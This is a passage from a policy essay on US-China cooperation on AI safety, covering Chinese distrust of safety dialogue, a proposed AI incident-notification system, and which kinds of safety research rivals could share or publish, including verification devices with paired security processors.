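Beijing does not reject AI safety itself. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) notes that the minister of state security's article on the risks of AI appeared the same weekend as Amodei's essay. China also published an updated framework for managing AI risks, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

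There is some evidence that Chinese officers would not treat an American company's work as private. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to the power of the American state. Xiao's finding is about what DeepMind's systems could do, not about safety research. But if they think the same way about safety research, a company's assurance that its methods are only for preventing accidents will do little to reassure them.

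A former American official has given China a reason to distrust even talks about AI safety. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks let the United States see where China is going with AI. Without them, Chu said, the United States would be cutting itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was arguing for more dialogue and no longer spoke for the government, but a Chinese official could fairly conclude that the Americans in the talks were also collecting intelligence. China can use the talks for the same purpose.

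On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that both sides would need to acknowledge that they are vulnerable for such a system, but would not need to trust each other.

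Reassuring a rival during a crisis would require its officials to answer the phone. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal agreement on AI.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

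Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of rival countries working together on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's hardware and security, or a partner hides a backdoor in the method |
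| **Protocols** | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who must report it | A state shapes the rules to suit its own companies |
| **Infrastructure** | Running a shared computing center for safety research | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them |
| **Evaluation** | Testing models together | A partner learns how to get more out of a dangerous model, or gains access to the model itself |

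They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification can be limited to confirming particular claims, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Some work in the harder areas is also easier. For example, rivals could test whether models produce false or biased content, or compare systems for monitoring agents without exchanging the models.

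Chip tracking is a checking tool, so China's alarm at it seems to contradict the finding on verification. The difference is probably that Washington planned to impose tracking unilaterally, while Bucknall and colleagues are writing about methods that rivals develop together, partly so that each can trust the result.

Their conclusions are judgments rather than experimental results, and none of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution. They also address how dangerous it is to share safety work, not how alarming it is to do the work alone. Methods for getting the most out of a dangerous model are among the riskiest to share, but B may worry most about them if A keeps them secret.

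### Does publishing a safety method help?

If A publishes the training method that made its agent reliable, B's agents can also complete a 100-step attack 90 percent of the time. A loses its advantage, and both countries will have fewer accidents. But both will also have a more usable weapon, and so may anyone else with a capable model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique, has raised this problem in a milder form. People rate a model's answers and developers train it toward the ones they prefer, which also makes the model perform better. Bucknall and colleagues use the technique to show how safety research can advance abilities as a side effect. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether its method would help people misuse AI. This would at least make researchers consider the question before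 publishing, though a rival would have little reason to trust their answer.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its nuclear locks, which prevent unauthorized detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and they did not make a bomb more powerful. Among AI safety tools, methods for securing model weights are the closest parallel. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on standards while keeping their own security arrangements confidential, as they already do with encryption.

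Publication helps most with verification devices, because a rival cannot trust a device it does not understand. The developers could publish the whole design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Aarne and Petrie warn that this may not be enough, since people have long suspected the NSA of putting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides justify every design choice to each other, or put two security processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock if their results differ.

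The second arrangement would make it harder for either side to cheat, but it might also let each side shut down the other's chips by building a processor that could be made to disagree on command. Both China and the United States would then face the danger that China saw in the H20.
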